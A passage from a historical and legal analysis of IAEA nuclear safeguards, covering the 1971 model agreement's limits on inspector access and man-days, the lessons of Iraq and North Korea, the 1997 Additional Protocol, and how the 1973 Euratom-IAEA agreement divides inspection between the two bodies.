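Other governments soon used the right of refusal more broadly. In 1983 the IAEA complained that some states rejected all inspectors of certain nationalities and that others had tried to limit the total number of inspectors. These practices made it harder to use a small staff well, but the director general had never referred a repeated refusal to the Board. The Agency preferred to persuade governments in private, sometimes without success.

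Inside a plant, inspectors may not operate equipment or give orders to staff, and must ask the operator to do what they need (paragraph 87). State officials may accompany them but may not delay them (paragraph 89). The IAEA must announce a routine inspection at least 24 hours ahead at plants with plutonium or uranium enriched to more than 5 per cent, and usually a week ahead elsewhere (paragraph 83). It may make some routine visits unannounced, chosen at random, but it must take the operator's production schedule into account and, where practicable, tell the state the general periods in which to expect these visits (paragraph 84).

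### Japan and the national accounts

Japan built up a national inspectorate and asked the IAEA to check its work on the same terms as Euratom's. The United States refused. It had a fair argument, because Euratom's inspectors came from several countries that watched one another, whereas Japanese officials would be checking Japanese companies for their own government.

The Committee resolved this by extending the arrangement to every state. Under paragraph 7 of the model agreement, each state must set up its own system to account for and control nuclear material, and the IAEA verifies that system's findings. Paragraph 31 requires the Agency to make full use of the national system and avoid unnecessary duplication. Under paragraph 81(b), a state that keeps good accounts, reports promptly and has officials independent of the plant operators can expect fewer inspections. Ryukichi Imai, who took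 part for Japan, wrote that safeguards should rely largely on national findings and not be a "Big Brother's watch over everybody's shoulder".

Paragraph 2 gives the IAEA the right and obligation "to ensure that safeguards will be applied" without specifying who applies them, which leaves room for others to do so.

Critics thought the Committee had gone too far. Küntzel quotes a British specialist who wrote in 1977 that IAEA safeguards were hardly more than a system of self-inspection. This is too harsh, because paragraph 7 also requires the IAEA to make independent measurements and observations. Under paragraphs 74 and 75, inspectors may audit the books, measure any declared material, watch operators take samples and obtain duplicates. But they may install their own instruments or attach seals only if the state has agreed in the detailed arrangements. Kratzer considered the combination of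 national accounts and independent checks one of the best features of the text. He wrote that a finding that nothing was missing had to rest on objective evidence, not on information from the inspected party.

Kratzer's defence holds for the material in the accounts. An inspector can weigh a bottle of plutonium to check its label, but only if the bottle is listed in those accounts.

Japan eventually got much of what it wanted. Its safeguards agreement follows Euratom's in many respects, and the IAEA may inspect less in both places because of the quality of the local system.

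### The unsettled meaning of a strategic point

The Committee made the Karlsruhe method a rule, whereas the treaty's preamble had only encouraged it. Under paragraph 76(c) of the model agreement, inspectors on routine visits may read the records, but inside the plant they may enter only the strategic points listed in the subsidiary arrangements. The subsidiary arrangements are detailed documents that the IAEA negotiates with each state, including a facility attachment for each plant.

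The old rules gave inspectors much more access. According to the IAEA, they could enter a reprocessing or fuel fabrication plant at all times once it held or handled more than 5 effective kilograms, a unit that weights nuclear material by its usefulness for weapons. The threshold for a reactor was 60 effective kilograms. Lawrence Scheinman and Mohamed Shaker, two authorities on the treaty whom Küntzel cites, saw the new limits as a sharp contrast with the Statute and a dramatic departure from the earlier system. In July 1970 the *New York Times* reported that American disarmament experts were concerned that inspectors would become little more than bookkeepers.

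How much this restricts an inspector depends on how many strategic points a plant has and who chooses them. Paragraph 116 defines a strategic point as a location, selected while the IAEA examines the plant's design, where inspectors can obtain and verify information that, combined with information from the other strategic points, is "necessary and sufficient" for safeguards. A strategic point may include any location where key measurements are made and where containment and surveillance are carried out.

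Both sides could accept this wording because each could rely on one of its adjectives, "necessary" or "sufficient". An inspector who was refused a view of the scrap recovery line could argue that the information from the other points was not sufficient and the list was therefore incomplete, while the operator could argue that the scrap line was not necessary. The paragraph provides no way to settle the dispute. Küntzel, drawing on a later article by Kratzer, concluded that the Committee had limited access in one paragraph and postponed the argument about its extent in another.

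The two chief negotiators explained the agreement differently within weeks of finishing it. Ungerer wrote that the state and the IAEA would define the strategic points jointly, while Kratzer, a few pages later, described them as locations "selected by the Agency in advance". Both descriptions fit the text. The IAEA examines the design and picks the points it wants, but inspectors have routine access to a point only once it is listed in the subsidiary arrangements, which need the state's agreement.

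Imai admitted that on a number of other occasions, too, not everyone shared the same understanding of what they had agreed to put in the document, partly because time had run short. How governments handled the subsidiary arrangements could therefore change the meaning of the principles.

The model agreement gives each side some reason to finish those arrangements. Until they specify the strategic points, inspectors checking a state's initial report may go to any location where they have grounds to think there is nuclear material (paragraph 76(a)). A state that wants to confine inspectors to strategic points therefore has to sign the arrangements. Afterwards the IAEA can re-examine a plant's design when conditions change or technology improves (paragraph 47), but it can add a strategic point only with the state's agreement. The model agreement thus accepted in principle the limit Bonn had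 sought, but left its extent to be negotiated separately for each plant.

### Ceilings on routine inspection

West Germany also wanted a numerical limit on inspections. The old rules capped the frequency of visits to small plants but not their length, and set no cap for large plants. The Committee began with a general instruction, in paragraph 78, to keep the number, intensity, duration and timing of routine inspections to the minimum consistent with effective safeguards, and then set ceilings in man-days. A man-day is a day on which one inspector has access to a plant for up to eight hours, and 300 man-days make a man-year.

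The ceilings depend on how much weapons-relevant material a plant holds or handles in a year, whichever is greater. The amount is measured in effective kilograms, defined in paragraph 104. One kilogram of plutonium counts as one effective kilogram. For uranium enriched to at least 1 per cent, the weight is multiplied by the square of the enrichment, so a tonne of reactor fuel enriched to 3 per cent counts as 0.9 effective kilograms and a tonne of uranium enriched to 90 per cent counts as 810.

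A plant with no more than 5 effective kilograms gets at most one routine inspection a year. Above that, paragraph 80 allows, with E standing for the number of effective kilograms:

- for a reactor or a sealed store, one sixth of a man-year, or 50 man-days;
- for any other plant with plutonium or uranium enriched to more than 5 per cent, 30 × √E man-days, but never less than 1.5 man-years, or 450 man-days;
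- for all other plants, one third of a man-year plus 0.4 × E, or 100 + 0.4 × E man-days.

A plutonium plant with E = 400 has a limit of 30 × 20 = 600 man-days a year, the equivalent of two inspectors working full time. The minimum limit of 450 applies to any plant below 225 effective kilograms, because 30 × √225 = 450. For ALKEM, with its capacity of about 200 kilograms of plutonium, the formula would give 424 man-days, so the minimum would raise its limit slightly, to 450.

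| Plant | Effective kilograms | Ceiling in man-days a year | Man-days per effective kilogram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel factory, 400 tonnes of 3 per cent uranium | 360 | 244 | 0.7 |
| Plutonium plant of ALKEM's size | 200 | 450 | 2.3 |
| Plutonium plant, 400 kg | 400 | 600 | 1.5 |
| Reprocessing plant of Barnwell's size | 15,000 | about 3,700 | 0.2 |

Because the ceiling on inspection rises with the square root of output, a plant that quadruples its output only doubles its ceiling. The loss that material accounting can miss, however, grows roughly in proportion to output. Large plants, where the accounts are weakest, therefore get the least inspection per kilogram. There is some sense in this, since inspection has economies of scale. For example, an inspector can observe a large batch in a tank as easily as a small one.

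Watching a plant around the clock takes three inspectors a day, or 1,095 man-days a year. The formula permits this only above about 1,330 effective kilograms. Kratzer accordingly wrote that the ceilings allowed continuous access at commercial reprocessing plants and at the larger plutonium factories. They do not allow it at a plant the size of the E = 400 example if production runs all year.

Two provisions make the caps less strict. First, the IAEA pools the allowances of all plants of one type in a country and may use the total where it sees fit, although the state can object to undue concentration on particular plants (paragraph 82). Second, the man-day is a loose unit. The IAEA pointed out that changing the film in a camera can use up one man-day, as can eight hours of continuous inspection.

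In practice, the instruction to keep inspections to a minimum, the bargaining over each facility attachment and the budget restrained inspectors far more than the ceilings did. The maximum for all the plants under IAEA safeguards in 1982 was about 43,000 man-days. The IAEA had agreed with governments, plant by plant, on about a quarter of that. It lacked the staff and money to carry out even the agreed amount, and managed about 54 per cent of it in 1981. If the same share applied in 1982, inspectors used some 13 per cent of what the model agreement allowed. Imai regretted that the Committee had not had time to discuss the paragraphs on frequency more thoroughly.

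### Special inspections as the counterweight

Under paragraph 73 of the model agreement, the IAEA may make a special inspection if it considers that the information from the state, including the state's explanations and the results of routine visits, is "not adequate for the Agency to fulfil its responsibilities". A special inspection can exceed the ceilings, go beyond the strategic points, or both.

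The procedure in paragraph 77 is slower than its purpose suggests. The IAEA and the state must consult at once, after which the IAEA may obtain access to additional places "in agreement with the State". If the state disagrees, it can bring the dispute before the Board or an arbitral tribunal. Where access is essential and urgent, the Board can call on the state to act without delay, even while a dispute is pending (paragraph 18). If the state still refuses, the Board can find that the IAEA is unable to verify that nothing has been diverted, and report this to the United Nations Security Council (paragraph 19).

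In principle, this answers the main objection to strategic points, because a state whose accounts look wrong can't use the agreed list to refuse wider access. But the IAEA must have a reason to ask for that access, and most reasons would come from inspections at the agreed points. Asking also amounts to a public statement that the Agency doubts a government's word, which a routine visit does not. Because the Committee made routine inspections so narrow, any step beyond them would be a diplomatic event.

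### Undeclared work in Iraq

Iraq joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969, and its safeguards agreement, based on the new model, came into force in 1972. Its main nuclear site was the research centre at Tuwaitha, south-east of Baghdad, where IAEA inspectors regularly checked the reactors and their fuel. On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed the centre's largest reactor, Osirak, before it had started up.

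According to *INFCIRC 153 After 25 Years* (1997), the attack on Osirak set off an argument about whether safeguards would have given warning of Iraqi misuse early enough to act on, and Americans who had recently worked as IAEA inspectors joined in publicly. In 1983 the IAEA wrote that Iraq had been abiding by its safeguards obligations and that the planned inspections of the reactor would have been more than adequate. The United States government commissioned a study of the model agreement's negotiating history, which it received in 1984, classified, and released only in 1996.

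By then Iraq had begun a secret programme to enrich uranium. The IAEA discovered its extent only in 1991, after the Gulf War, when the Security Council gave inspectors the right to go anywhere in the country. At Tuwaitha, Iraqi scientists had worked on enrichment and separated a few grams of plutonium in buildings near those that inspectors visited. At Tarmiya, north of Baghdad, they had built a plant that separated uranium isotopes with large electromagnets, a method the United States had used in the Second World War and abandoned as wasteful. Iraq had declared none of this, and in July 1991 the Board found that Iraq had broken its safeguards agreement.

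Inspectors came to Iraq in November 1990 and accounted for all of the declared fuel. Iraqi officials later admitted that they had started a crash programme that August to extract the highly enriched uranium from that fuel and make a bomb. The war interrupted the work. The accounting system was working as the Karlsruhe scientists had designed it to, but it might still have been too slow for that fuel, because months passed between inspections.

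The IAEA had known about the larger gap. In its 1985 technical account, it explained that a state makes two promises under the model agreement, to divert nothing and to submit all its nuclear material. The agreement contains procedures for checking the first promise but not the second, and in particular none for establishing whether the initial inventory is complete. The Agency called the omission noteworthy and easy to understand, since its Statute did not allow it to search for secret activities. In 1983 it had written that no state would let foreign inspectors roam its territory and that national intelligence services would probably detect any significant hidden plant, but foreign intelligence services missed most of Iraq's secret programme.

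### The Additional Protocol and managed access

The IAEA concluded from Iraq, and from later events in North Korea, that it had to look for undeclared material and activities as well as count what states declared. It could take some steps under the existing agreements, such as collecting environmental samples where inspectors already had access, but it asked for new legal authority to take others. A committee of member states negotiated a model Additional Protocol in 1996 and 1997, and the Board approved it in May 1997.

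In addition to reporting its nuclear material, a state that accepts the protocol must describe every building on a nuclear site, nuclear fuel research that uses no nuclear material, its uranium mines, the manufacture of equipment such as centrifuge parts, and certain exports. The IAEA can ask to visit any place on a nuclear site with 24 hours' notice, or two hours if inspectors are already there. It may also ask for access to the other places a state has reported and, to take environmental samples, to any location it names. Inspectors wipe surfaces with cotton swabs, and a laboratory can identify tiny particles of uranium or plutonium on the swabs. If the state can't grant access away from its nuclear sites, it must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the IAEA in another way.

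At Tuwaitha these rules would have covered the buildings next door. Tarmiya would have been harder, because Iraq would presumably not have reported it and the IAEA would have needed a lead to name the site.

Wider access revived the fear of losing secrets, this time in laboratories and workshops that inspectors had never visited. The protocol responded with managed access, a term that negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention had already used. Under Article 7, a state may ask for arrangements that protect commercially sensitive information, prevent the spread of knowledge useful for weapons, or meet safety and security requirements. These arrangements must not stop the IAEA from doing the work needed to give credible assurance that nothing undeclared is at the location.

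A company developing new centrifuge rotors could, for example, cover the rotors, clear the drawings off the desks and lead inspectors along a fixed route. If the inspectors had come to check whether anyone had used uranium in the building, the company would still have to let them take swabs or settle the question by some equally convincing means. Strategic points protect secrets by fixing in advance where inspectors may go, whereas managed access keeps the site open to them and has the two sides work out during the visit how to answer a particular question while hiding as much as possible.

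Germany, reunified since 1990, took part with many of the same concerns as in 1970 but much less influence, mainly because it could no longer make its membership of the treaty depend on the result. It also had less new technology to defend, having closed its reprocessing plant and abandoned its fast breeder. German suppliers' part in Iraq's centrifuge programme probably made it harder to argue for lighter inspection. German negotiators reacted to proposals from the IAEA's staff without presenting a plan of their own, had little high-level political support and ended up largely isolated. They had more success with their complaint about the nuclear powers' lighter burden.

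The protocol does contain limits that German industry could welcome. It provides for managed access and forbids the IAEA to verify a state's new declarations "mechanistically or systematically", so an inspector needs a reason for each visit beyond routine checking. However, the protocol also made it easier for the IAEA to get inspectors approved. A state that does not object to an inspector within three months has accepted him, whereas under the model agreement silence left him without permission. Germany signed in 1998, and the protocol came into force there and in the other non-nuclear members of the European Union in April 2004.

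### How far the 1971 limits were to blame

The Committee can reasonably be criticized for these limits. Under paragraph 76(c), inspectors at Tuwaitha went to a few agreed points and had no routine reason to look elsewhere on the site. A staff that must keep its work to a minimum, avoid interference and obtain consent for each inspector is unlikely to become curious. The agreement could also mislead governments and suppliers, who took a clean report on Iraq's declared fuel as reassurance about its nuclear activities as a whole. West Germany and Japan pressed hardest for these limits, so they share some of the responsibility.

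The old rules would not have uncovered Iraq's programme either. They gave inspectors access at all times to large plants that a state had submitted, and nowhere else, so a government could keep a site secret by not submitting it. The model agreement required a state to declare everything, which made it the first IAEA system under which concealing a nuclear plant was itself a breach. Bonn's demands reduced what inspectors could see inside declared plants, but Iraq did its most important work elsewhere. Almost no government in 1970, including those of the superpowers, would have let inspectors search its territory.

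Lawyers still disagree about whether the IAEA already had the authority it needed. One side argues that it could have demanded access to undeclared sites and failed to try. They rely on paragraph 2, which gives the Agency the right and obligation to ensure safeguards on "all" nuclear material in peaceful use, and on the special inspections of paragraph 73. *Additional Protocol Negotiating History* (2014), a post on the blog Arms Control Law, argues for a narrower reading based on the protocol's negotiating record. It quotes *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and Houck, 2010), which found that whether the IAEA needed new authority was fundamental to many decisions in 1996 and 1997 but received relatively little debate.

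That finding is weaker support than it appears. Governments may ask for explicit authority because none exists, or to settle a dispute about authority that already exists. In February 1992, before the negotiations began, the Board reaffirmed the IAEA's right to make special inspections, including at places a state had not declared, without changing the 1971 text.

The Agency tested that right a year later. Its samples from North Korea did not match what the government had reported about its plutonium, and American satellite pictures showed two sites that looked like hidden waste stores. In February 1993 the IAEA asked for a special inspection of both. North Korea refused, and in March it announced that it would leave the treaty. The Board declared North Korea in breach of its agreement and reported it to the Security Council, as the model agreement provides. Inspectors did not get into the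 two sites. The 1971 text let the IAEA demand access and expose a refusal once it had information from outside the strategic points and was willing to confront a government, both of which it had lacked in Iraq before 1991.

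## How the 1973 agreement divides inspection between Euratom and the IAEA

When Euratom and the IAEA began negotiating at the Egmont Palace in Brussels on 9 November 1971, they disagreed about the meaning of "verification". Article III of the NPT makes verification the only purpose of safeguards, and the Euratom states had asked in 1967 for the IAEA to verify Euratom's inspections. Each delegation could therefore use the word to support its own position.

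The IAEA took "verification" to mean that its inspectors would enter the plants and check the nuclear material, as negotiators of earlier arms control treaties had understood the term. Bonn took it to mean only checking Euratom's methods without entering the plants, although the joint mandate also allowed IAEA inspectors to occasionally accompany Euratom's inspectors as observers.

Helmut Sigrist, the German director-general responsible for Euratom's external relations, led the European delegation. His counterpart, David Fischer, had run the IAEA's external relations since 1957. Participants recalled years later that Sigrist, looking grim, opened by insisting that Euratom would carry out the inspections and the IAEA would only audit the books and occasionally accompany Euratom's inspectors. Fischer replied just as firmly that the treaty had given the task to the IAEA, which was willing to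 cooperate with the Community in carrying it out.

One participant remembered that the Commission's side defended its inspection powers like lions. Fischer had instructions to apply the model agreement, which the IAEA thought already contained enough concessions to Euratom. He also had to avoid setting a precedent for Japan.

The talks went badly at first, partly because Euratom's negotiators barely knew the model agreement and the IAEA's barely understood how the European Community worked. When the third round opened on 22 February 1972, the CIA doubted in its *Central Intelligence Bulletin* (1972) that an early agreement was possible. But the IAEA delegation, which was more united, moved the discussion from principles to practical arrangements and kept making new proposals. Sigrist had to clear each step with the member states, which was sometimes harder than negotiating with the IAEA.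 The two sides settled the text in July 1972, after seven rounds, as Fischer noted in *IAEA/EURATOM Agreement*, an explanation he published after the signing.

The last quarrel was over the agreement's title. Fischer wanted to call it a safeguards agreement. Sigrist insisted on "verification agreement" because, in his view, Euratom applied the safeguards and the IAEA only verified them. They settled on a neutral title, an agreement "in implementation of Article III" of the NPT. At home, Bonn kept calling it the *Verifikationsabkommen* and used that word in the heading of the bill to approve it, the Deutscher Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zu dem Übereinkommen vom 5. April 1973* (1973). A West German official later admitted to nuclear managers that only the Germans called it that.

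The agreement has 98 articles and a Protocol of 25 more. The Centre for International Law reproduces the full text as *1973 Agreement Between Belgium, Denmark, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands* (1973). In the preamble, the phrase "verification agreement" appears only in a passage about what the Euratom states had declared when they signed the NPT.

Article 3 contains the compromise. Under Article 3(a), Euratom applies its safeguards and cooperates with the IAEA. Under Article 3(b), the IAEA applies "its safeguards" in a way that enables it to verify the "findings" of Euratom's system, including through independent measurements and observations. The word "findings" went against Bonn. The IAEA could verify Euratom's methods from an office by reading manuals and reports, but to verify a finding that a store holds, say, 12 kilograms of plutonium, someone may have to weigh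 the plutonium.

The rest of the main text follows the model agreement closely, usually with Euratom in place of the state. Euratom got most of its special treatment in the Protocol, which regulates how the two inspectorates work together.

### Reports and plant designs

Plant operators send their reports to Euratom, which checks and analyses them and keeps central accounts (Protocol, Article 6). Every month Euratom sends the IAEA the changes in each plant's stock (Protocol, Article 7). After a stocktaking it sends the material balance and a list of what the operator found (Protocol, Article 8). The IAEA uses these reports to keep an inventory of all the nuclear material in the seven states (Article 41).

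At its headquarters, the IAEA receives only figures that Euratom has already processed. But its inspectors can also read the operators' own records at the plants (Articles 74(a) and 76(c)), so anyone who altered a figure on its way to Vienna would have to alter the plant's records as well to avoid detection. Plants may keep these records in German, but Euratom must then help the inspectors read them (Article 52).

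Euratom also collects the design information, using a questionnaire agreed with the IAEA (Protocol, Article 2). The two organisations examine the designs jointly and write the agreed results, including the strategic points, into the subsidiary arrangements (Protocol, Article 3). Ungerer's view that both sides would choose the points together therefore prevailed over Kratzer's in the Euratom states.

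Under Article 48, IAEA inspectors may visit a plant, in cooperation with Euratom and the government concerned, to check that it matches its drawings. Article 8(c) lets Euratom keep the most sensitive drawings instead of the government, so a West German company still handed them over only to European officials.

According to the Deutscher Bundestag's *Bericht und Antrag des Auswärtigen Ausschusses* (1974), the foreign affairs committee's report on the bill, the West German government expected that the agreed limits on access might mean some operators had to rebuild parts of their plants to close off sensitive areas to IAEA inspectors. It expected hardly any other technical changes. In 1973, Ungerer noted the further advantage that Euratom's inspectors would also no longer enter every part of a plant during inspections that IAEA inspectors attended.

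Each plant's facility attachment, which is confidential, sets out the methods of inspection and the estimated man-days for both organisations. Euratom proposes the methods and the amount of inspection (Protocol, Article 4), and the two sides then prepare the attachment together (Protocol, Article 5). Writing the first draft gave Euratom an advantage, because the IAEA had to argue for every addition. By the time of the signing, according to Fischer, the two organisations had already drawn up attachments for several plants of different types. They had also negotiated the main technical details for reprocessing plants, fuel factories and conversion plants, the kinds of plant that West German companies worried about most.

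### When the IAEA may act itself

Euratom draws up the general schedule of inspections in cooperation with the IAEA (Protocol, Article 15). The two agree in advance, for each type of plant and sometimes for a single plant, on how IAEA inspectors will attend (Protocol, Article 16). Before an inspection, Euratom tells the IAEA the number, type and contents of the items its inspectors will check, so that the IAEA can decide on statistical grounds whether to send its own inspectors (Protocol, Article 17). Afterwards, Euratom gives the IAEA its working papers if IAEA inspectors were present, and an inspection report if they were not (Protocol, Article 21).

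Inside the plant, the IAEA's inspectors work at the same time as Euratom's. Whenever the IAEA's inspectors can achieve their purpose by observing Euratom's, they must do so (Protocol, Article 14(b)). For example, when Euratom's inspector weighs a container of plutonium, the IAEA's inspector records the weight from the display but doesn't weigh the container again.

The IAEA's inspectors may do more than observe in two cases. If the organisations can foresee that observing will not be enough, they write the IAEA's own tasks into the subsidiary arrangements. If the need is unforeseeable, the inspectors may act on the spot where they find this "essential and urgent" and could not otherwise do their job, for example if a seal is broken and Euratom's inspector does not want to open the container. The wording leaves this judgement to them, and they do not need Euratom's permission. But they must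 stay within the strategic points unless the IAEA arranges a special inspection (Articles 73 and 77).

In its summary of the bill, the government told the Bundestag that IAEA inspectors could carry out inspections themselves in "special, precisely defined cases". This fairly described the arrangements then planned, but the Protocol does not limit how many such cases the two organisations may define. The IAEA could therefore gain a much larger role without a treaty amendment if Euratom agreed. The IAEA gained such a role at the most sensitive plants a few years later, when the two organisations set up joint teams.

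The Protocol also reduces the element of surprise. Article 84 repeats the model agreement's rule that the IAEA may make some routine inspections without notice. But under Article 10 of the Protocol, the IAEA has to coordinate even these with Euratom, so some Euratom officials would know that an inspector was coming even if the operator did not.

The IAEA can normally inspect nuclear material before it leaves one country and after it arrives in another, but the agreement exempts transfers within the Community (Articles 71(b), 93 and 96). The exemption preserved the common nuclear market, and it covered France, which had not joined the agreement. If a West German company shipped more than one effective kilogram of plutonium to a French plant, Euratom had to notify the IAEA. If the IAEA did not apply safeguards to the material in France, Euratom also had to arrange for the French government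 to confirm within three months that it had taken responsibility for it (Article 94). IAEA inspectors could measure the plutonium during a routine visit to the West German plant, but they had no right to make a special check on the shipment or follow it into France.

### Dividing the man-days

Article 80 repeats the model agreement's ceilings on routine inspection, but the operative figures for plants in the Euratom states are the much lower estimates in the facility attachments. Article 11 of the Protocol requires Euratom and the IAEA to take account of Euratom's inspections when they decide how much the IAEA will inspect. They then calculate each organisation's inspection effort by agreed rules, tested on worked examples (Protocol, Article 12).

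Fischer called these rules crucial to the agreement. They take into account how independently Euratom's inspectors can check the operators' books, so the IAEA could do less inspection itself.

The rules are confidential, but later accounts describe the outcome. Depending on the type of plant, Euratom would use 20 to 50 per cent of the model agreement's ceiling, and the IAEA 6 to 15 per cent. IAEA inspectors would observe about 20 to 35 per cent of Euratom's inspections. The shares for a plant that handles 400 kilograms of plutonium a year, which has a ceiling of 600 man-days, are as follows.

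| Inspectorate | Share of the ceiling | Man-days a year |
|---|---|---|
| Euratom | 20–50% | 120–300 |
| IAEA | 6–15% | 36–90 |
| Both together | 26–65% | 156–390 |

At both ends of the range, the IAEA has three man-days for every ten of Euratom's, which fits the reported share of inspections it would observe. If every inspection took the same effort and the IAEA matched Euratom's inspectors one for one, attending 30 per cent of the inspections would use its whole allowance. The planners evidently expected IAEA inspectors to spend nearly all their time observing Euratom's inspections.

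With 36 to 90 man-days, the IAEA could station one inspector at the plant for about 7 to 18 working weeks. If it watched the plant around the clock, with three inspectors a day, it would run out after 12 to 30 days. Even Euratom could keep up such a watch for only 40 to 100 days. Since neither organisation could see everything that happened, both had to rely on seals, stocktaking and random samples.

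Under Article 13 of the Protocol, the low estimates are the maximum only in normal operating conditions and only as long as Euratom carries out the inspections it promised, supplies its reports and keeps the information about its own system valid. This is one of the best clauses in the agreement, because it ties the IAEA's trust in Euratom to work that the IAEA can see. If Euratom cut its inspectorate to save money, it would lose its claim to light inspection.

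The IAEA cannot raise its own figure unilaterally. If it believes that Euratom has broken a condition, it must take the matter to a Liaison Committee of representatives from both organisations (Protocol, Article 25). The committee meets at least once a year, and more often at a lower level to discuss particular plants. It has no casting vote and can only propose new estimates to the parties. The IAEA may still take urgent action under the main agreement in the meantime. If it considers extra stocktaking work essential, it must first discuss this in the committee and get agreement (Protocol, Article 23). This gave operators some protection against a sudden order to shut down and clean out their plants. Governments have no seats on the committee, so Bonn had to work through Euratom there.

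A disagreement that the committee cannot settle can go to the IAEA's Board or to arbitration. Euratom and the states together choose two arbitrators, the IAEA chooses two, and these four elect a chairman (Article 22). Few inspectors would start such a procedure over a dozen man-days, so in practice the side content with the existing estimate, usually Euratom, had the advantage.

### A thin layer over a thick one

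With so few man-days, the IAEA could not repeat Euratom's measurements. Fischer explained that it would instead lay a "thin" layer of samples over Euratom's "fatter" one. Operators of fuel factories, reprocessing plants and enrichment plants constantly take samples to measure what goes in and comes out. Euratom requires operators to give it some of these samples, which it analyses to check their reports. The IAEA gets duplicates of some of Euratom's samples, has them analysed and compares the results with the operators' and Euratom's figures.

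A small number of duplicates can be surprisingly effective. Suppose that someone has falsified a fraction f of the results. A duplicate chosen at random then has a probability of 1 − f of coming from an honest one. If the IAEA takes n duplicates, the probability that all of them come from honest results is (1 − f)^n. The chance of catching at least one false result is therefore:

1 − (1 − f)^n

If 10 per cent of the results are false, 22 duplicates will reveal at least one false result about 90 per cent of the time, since 0.9 multiplied by itself 22 times is about 0.1.

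| Share of results falsified | Chance that 22 duplicates catch it | Duplicates needed for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 99% | 11 |
| 10% | 90% | 22 |
| 5% | 68% | 45 |
| 1% | 20% | 230 |

The formula does not include the total number of samples. Twenty-two duplicates check 1,000 Euratom samples nearly as well as they check 200, which is why the IAEA could check such a small share of the samples at a busy plant. The method is poor at catching someone who falsifies only a few results.

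For example, the plant with 400 kilograms of plutonium might handle it in 100 batches of 4 kilograms. An operator who wants to hide the theft of 8 kilograms, enough for a bomb, could take two whole batches and invent their results. Only 2 per cent of the results would then be false, and by the formula the IAEA would have about a 36 per cent chance of catching him with 22 duplicates. For a 90 per cent chance, it would need duplicates from 69 batches, which is no longer a small sample. It would do better to count the containers and check their seals.

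He could also take 80 grams from every batch and overstate each one by 2 per cent. Duplicates would reveal this clearly, because the average of 22 samples has a random error of only about 0.2 per cent if the laboratory's error for a single sample is about 1 per cent. Duplicate sampling is therefore good at detecting many small thefts but poor at detecting a few large ones.

### What the formula takes for granted

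The calculation assumes that the person who falsifies results does not know which ones the IAEA will check. If he knows, he can report those honestly and falsify the rest, and his risk of detection falls to zero however many duplicates the IAEA takes. Inspectors therefore need the operator to commit to a figure for each batch before anyone selects the samples. Article 17 of the Protocol helps by requiring Euratom to send the IAEA an advance statement of what the items contain, based on the operator's information.

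Fischer made the method conditional on purely random sampling and on the IAEA being able to verify the measurements of both the operator and Euratom. The Protocol partly meets these conditions. The two organisations agree beforehand on a technique for random selection (Protocol, Article 18), and IAEA inspectors may watch the sampling and analysis (Article 75(a)). The IAEA can also arrange for the analysis of standard samples whose contents it knows, which would expose a careless or dishonest laboratory (Article 75(c)).

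Article 22 of the Protocol is the weak point in this division. The IAEA's samples must come from the same randomly selected batches as Euratom's, and the inspectors take both sets together. The IAEA may sample independently only where this is necessary to keep its inspection effort low, and only by prior agreement. Joint sampling saves the operator from handling material twice, but it means that the IAEA's sample is not statistically independent of Euratom's. If someone has kept a batch out of Euratom's selection, the IAEA will not sample it either.

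Substituted samples cause a related problem. The Karlsruhe scientists had warned in 1970 that an operator might draw his sample from the wrong tank. If he did, Euratom and the IAEA would both receive the same wrong liquid, and their analyses would agree. A duplicate sample can show that someone has misreported the contents of a bottle, but only an inspector who watches the sampling can confirm where the liquid came from. The IAEA planned to attend no more than about a third of Euratom's inspections.

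Duplicate samples therefore gave good protection against an operator who lied to both inspectorates, or a Euratom laboratory that miscalculated or covered up for a plant, but little against Euratom inspectors who helped to choose the samples dishonestly.

### Who got what they wanted

Fischer won on the legal question, and Bonn's original idea of a check on Euratom without any right to inspect plants was dropped. IAEA inspectors could enter West German plants, measure nuclear material independently and carry out a special inspection if Euratom's information was inadequate. The IAEA also draws its own final conclusion, stating how much material is unaccounted for in each area and how accurate that figure is (Article 30).

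In the plants, the arrangement was closer to what Sigrist had asked for. Euratom carried out the inspections, and the IAEA attended about a quarter or a third of them, mostly to observe. West German managers had less to fear from this than from the IAEA's ordinary system, because they would see IAEA inspectors for a fraction of the time the model agreement allowed, at points fixed in advance and with Euratom inspectors they already knew. Euratom and the governments also had to consent to each IAEA inspector (Article 9).

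The Deutscher Bundestag report of 1974 records that members of the foreign affairs committee asked about double inspection and industrial espionage. The government answered that the technical rules largely ruled out double inspection at the plants' expense, and that the IAEA had undertaken to protect business secrets. The committee accepted this and approved the bill unanimously, even though many Christian Democrats opposed the NPT itself. However, the government had some reason to present the result favourably, and nobody had yet tried the system in a plant.

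The Commission kept its inspectorate and gained international recognition for it. In return, Euratom now had to satisfy itself that nobody in the seven states diverted material from peaceful use to nuclear explosives, as well as checking that companies used material as they had declared. This removed one of the Soviet Union's better objections to Euratom. States could still use material for military purposes other than explosives, such as submarine reactors. Article 14 let them take material out of safeguards for such a purpose if this broke no earlier promise of peaceful use. The IAEA had a say in the timing and reporting but no right to approve the military activity.

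The IAEA was less successful in preventing a precedent. The West German government told the committee that it expected the IAEA to inspect more in Japan than in the Euratom states, but Japan obtained many of the same arrangements. Article 23 allows new Community members without nuclear weapons to join the agreement and suspends the safeguards under their own agreements with the IAEA. The IAEA's *The Text of the Agreement Between Belgium, Denmark* records the accession of Greece, Spain, Sweden and Poland, among others.

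### If Euratom's members colluded

The agreement is weakest against a diversion that Euratom's own inspectors help to hide. Euratom plans the inspections, collects the reports, knows when the IAEA is coming and helps to select the samples. If the Euratom governments had decided together to divert plutonium, they could have used all these powers to hide it.

The IAEA would still have had some information that Euratom did not control. It could inspect deliveries from outside the Community as they arrived (Article 96) and compare them with the exporters' figures, so it would know how much American uranium had gone in. It could also estimate from the reactors' power output how much plutonium the fuel should contain. The conspirators would have had to make their false accounts agree with these figures year after year. They could have hidden a small diversion within the measurement errors of a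 large reprocessing plant, but a big one would have been hard to reconcile with the figures.

If Euratom refused a special inspection, the Board could go to the United Nations Security Council, as under the model agreement (Articles 18 and 19). The Board did not need to prove a diversion, and Euratom could not take the Board's finding to arbitration. But France, a founding member of Euratom, and Britain, which joined in 1973, both had vetoes in the Security Council, and either could have blocked action against a conspiracy that included it. In practice the United States, which supplied the reactor fuel and had its own intelligence services, was a stronger check than anything in the agreement.

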